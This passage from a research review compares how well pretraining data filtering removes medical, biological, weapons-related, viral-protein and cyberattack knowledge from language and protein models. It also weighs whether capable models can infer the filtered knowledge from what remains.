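Loss is a biased measure of how well filtering works, particularly for loss masking, which directly stops the model from learning to output medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. All the filtered models scored near chance. On everyday medical questions, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism.

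That model had read every medical token in its training text as context but still did not learn the answers. This is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' experiment on an invented president, in which a model could learn to produce the president's name only if it was trained to predict the name.

A simple classifier could still distinguish medical from non-medical tokens using the filtered models' internal states, almost as well as it could using those of the unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was much harder using the small models trained with token filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtered models learn to recognize medicine mainly as unfamiliar text.

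Scores in biology fell slightly with token filtering, while scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not change noticeably. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. At any given medical loss, the model had a lower biology loss with token filtering than with document filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained their own models with both methods. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with no filter.

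| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Biology, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage as the other filter to both medicine and biology. With either method, medical loss rose roughly three or four times as much as biology loss. These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford, because Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the two filters to have the same effect on medicine. They do show that a strong token filter can considerably damage biology as well.

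Glarou and Jaggi's filter also affected many tokens, replacing 15% of all tokens in the three smaller models' training text and 20% in the largest model's.

### Errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford tested how much mistakes matter by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

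When a is 0.89, flipping 10% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. When there were few errors, a small increase made the filter much weaker, but further increases had less and less effect. We would expect this pattern if the effect depends on the factor by which the filter reduces the medical text, as in the invented calculation above.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging any token that might be medical. This catches nearly all the medical text, but also much harmless text. Larger models tolerated such aggressive filtering better because they could learn the other subjects from the text that remained, though every model's loss on non-medical text rose somewhat.

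The filter was also only about a tenth as effective when Rathi and Radford turned it on after 40% of training. A model can evidently learn a good deal of medicine early and retain it through long training on other data.

### Topic and difficulty

All of these filters select text by topic, not by how hard it is to predict. In a passage about inserting a catheter, a token filter removes the word "the" as well as the name of an unusual complication. The experiments show that a model learns most of its medical knowledge from text that a classifier can recognize as medical, but they don't show that it learns this knowledge from the hard-to-predict tokens in that text.

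Researchers could test whether hard-to-predict tokens drive what a model learns about medicine by hiding only the medical tokens with the highest excess loss from one model and an equal number of easy medical tokens from another. If they do, the first model should know far less medicine than the second. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi made this comparison. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects tokens related to medical knowledge, while an ideal filter would remove the tokens that most improve the unwanted capability. Some of those tokens may not look medical.

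The closest thing to a filter based on loss is in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One method flagged a document if a model specialized in harmful text had a much lower loss on it than an ordinary model did. Rho-1 also subtracts one model's loss from another's, but it uses the difference to choose which tokens to keep rather than which documents to remove.

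The loss-based method was worse at recognizing harmful documents than two classifiers that judged the content directly. But Chen and colleagues compared the methods on artificial documents written by a language model, and they never pretrained a model on text filtered by loss. Their results also show that such a comparison can mislead, because the classifier that did best on the artificial documents was useless as a second check on real training text. Adding it left the model with slightly more knowledge of the weapons than using no filter did.

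### Documents about biological risk

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues scored every document in a corpus with their second-best classifier and removed those that scored above a threshold. They replaced these with documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers of documents.

They tested the models on multiple-choice questions related to such weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The filter lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8% without significantly lowering scores on general knowledge, code and prose. This cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove.

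O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*, with a stronger starting model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and stopped when the unfiltered model answered about half the questions on a similar biology test correctly. The questions cover harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training set. The strict version discarded the rest, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in a short final stage of training on higher-quality text.

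O'Brien wrote in a post about the work that the filtered models scored close to chance on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The strict filter wasn't very precise, though. In the final stage, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged, which suggests that the strict version threw out many harmless ones. The model could be trained without them because they were a small part of a large corpus. The strict version was therefore less selective than a filter that removes only the few tokens that matter.

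The two studies probably differ mainly in how broadly they filtered. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold to avoid measurable harm to other abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately risked removing too much. This is uncertain because Chen and colleagues did not report what share of the documents they removed, and the models and questions also differed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note a third case, in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They suspect that the filter's details matter a great deal, and point out that developers often leave them out of their public documentation.

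Even when a filter works, further training on the removed material or documents supplied with a question can restore what it took away.

### Proteins from viruses

Protein databases avoid much of the labelling problem because they record which organism each protein comes from. A protein language model trains on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to predict the ones hidden from it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they removed all viral proteins from the training data. In another, they also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms, and in the rest they removed narrower groups of proteins.

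The filter was highly selective. It raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats in the model with 650 million parameters, while the loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at every model size. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, but had no clear effect on it in the smaller models.

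These averages combine very uneven results across virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss among the families with enough test data. It was also the only family with a statistically clear drop in mutation scores, and scores for some other families barely changed.

The unfiltered models were best at predicting proteins from that same family. Across families, the filter tended to raise the loss more where the unfiltered model predicted better (the correlation between the unfiltered loss and the rise in loss was about −0.5). A filter can take away only what the model would otherwise have learned, so it has little effect on a subject that models of that size handle poorly. A good average result is therefore weak evidence that a filter has removed any particular knowledge.

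### Cyberattack material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterwards, so Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data.

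*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, which requires a model to exploit real flaws in software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained with the material had scored 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 of those points. About five sixths of the improvement remained without the material that Moonshot had identified as relevant.

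However, this did not cleanly test filtering before pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The base model's pretraining data may well have included text about cyberattacks. In that case, the filter removed only some additional practice. The rest of the later training could then have made the existing knowledge easier to use, much as reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly reorders options that a base model already ranks highly.

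### Facts and skills

The following table puts the results for language models on one scale, the share of the score above chance that disappeared with filtering.

| Study | What the developers removed | Test | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | Medical exams | Nearly all |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents with terms from a list | Questions on biology | Nearly all |
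| Chen and colleagues | Documents flagged by a classifier | Questions on weapons-related science | 33% |
| Moonshot | Cyberattack material | Exploiting software flaws | About 10% |

Filtering seems to work better on factual knowledge than on general skill. A model can hardly learn the correct dose of a drug except from text that states it, and such text is easy to recognize. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code whether the aim is to exploit the flaw or repair it, so a model can practise on millions of ordinary programs. In the quantization model, where networks learn separate skills in order of usefulness, a fact is a skill that is useful for only one subject. Tracing what a program does reduces the loss on many kinds of text, so a model can still learn to do it after one subject is removed.

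*Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse safety methods, observes that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events fairly easily, whereas removing abstract concepts or viewpoints requires a language model to recognize them. Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering has worked for whole fields of science and engineering, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Their survey complicates the contrast between facts and abstract concepts, because filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, which one would expect to be mostly factual.

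The comparison in the table is also unfair because both the models and the tests differ. The small models that lacked medical knowledge had never seen the removed text, while Moonshot applied its filter to an enormous model that was already trained. A multiple-choice exam can detect missing facts directly, but a model working as an agent can try many approaches to a software flaw and check which succeed. Missing one piece of information may slow it down without preventing a solution.

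Some evidence conflicts with this. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that gives a model a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Only that group learns from training text on the subject, and the developer can later delete the group. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering out the text. Both methods reduced what the models learned about two mainly factual subjects, virology and nuclear physics, and two skill-heavy ones, cybersecurity and an obscure programming language.

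But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Cybersecurity writing is full of product names, version numbers and standard phrases, and a model that has never seen them will have a higher loss on that writing even if it understands programs as well as a model that has. Anthropic notes this limitation and says some capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

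A proper test would create two versions of the same corpus, one without text about a factual subject and the other without an equal amount of text about a skill, then train the same model on each and score both on practical tasks. Until someone runs it, the idea that filtering removes facts more effectively than skills is a reasonable expectation with scattered evidence behind it.

### Inferring what the filter removed

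The most serious objection to filtering is that a capable model may infer the removed knowledge from harmless text. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that names the capital of France but keeps an article about a new president moving into the Élysée Palace and a travel guide that places the palace in Paris. A good reader can still infer the capital from those two texts. A reader of O'Brien's post argued that a model might similarly derive dangerous knowledge from general principles when asked in neutral terms.

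If this happens often, recall is the wrong measure of a filter, because the model doesn't depend on the tokens the filter misses. It would also be evidence against the idea that a model learns a capability from a few tokens, since the same knowledge would be spread thinly over a lot of ordinary text.

The protein models are an example of partial inference. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196. Models that had never trained on viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), presumably because they had learned regularities that hold for proteins in general. Consistent with this, Maiwald and colleagues found that in the two largest models, the filter did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays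 stable than to predictions of how well it does its job for the virus. Stability should depend on chemistry common to all proteins.

Related work on biological models suggests that low scores can understate what a filtered model has learned. The AI company Scale, working with several universities and research centres, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers even when its developers filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data.

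Defenders of filtering can reply that it became more effective as models grew in several controlled series of models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's experiments on medicine, and from 50 million to 5 billion in the work Anthropic describes. It also widened over most of the size range in the protein study. We would expect the gap to narrow if larger models were quickly recovering the knowledge that the filters had removed.

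The reply is weaker than it looks. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models doesn't always widen with size. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, document filtering raised the loss on medical answers by 1.39 at 113 million parameters but by only 1.27 at 1 billion. Filtered models can also improve while the gap widens, as they did in the protein study, where the unfiltered models improved faster. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, so a filtered model could fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart at every size and still eventually reach the level of capability that worried the developer.

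Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They argue that filtering would still be useful, because a model that has to work out an answer step by step must write down a lot of reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what the model is doing. Monitoring helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not one that has released the weights. For open-weight models, O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models become more capable.

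A model cannot infer an arbitrary fact, such as the serial number of a particular machine, if nothing in the text left after filtering depends on it, however intelligent the model is. Much practical knowledge also comes from trial and error, and a model may be able to narrow down the possibilities without knowing which of them works. It may therefore derive a general principle from the text but lack the details needed to apply it.

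As of late 2026, the published evidence doesn't show how much filtered knowledge large models can reconstruct. The biggest model in these controlled comparisons has 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, and modern models also reason at length before they answer. We would expect Moonshot's result if a very capable model can reconstruct much of what a filter removes, but also if the base model already had the knowledge, if the filter missed important material, or if hacking is mostly ordinary programming skill.

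Researchers could separate these explanations by filtering a subject out of a corpus before pretraining, then testing models on two sets of questions about it. Answers to the first set would follow from the remaining text, and answers to the second would appear only in the removed text. If larger models trained on the filtered corpus improved only on the first set, they would be inferring the answers. If they improved on both, the filter would probably have missed some of the text it was meant to remove.
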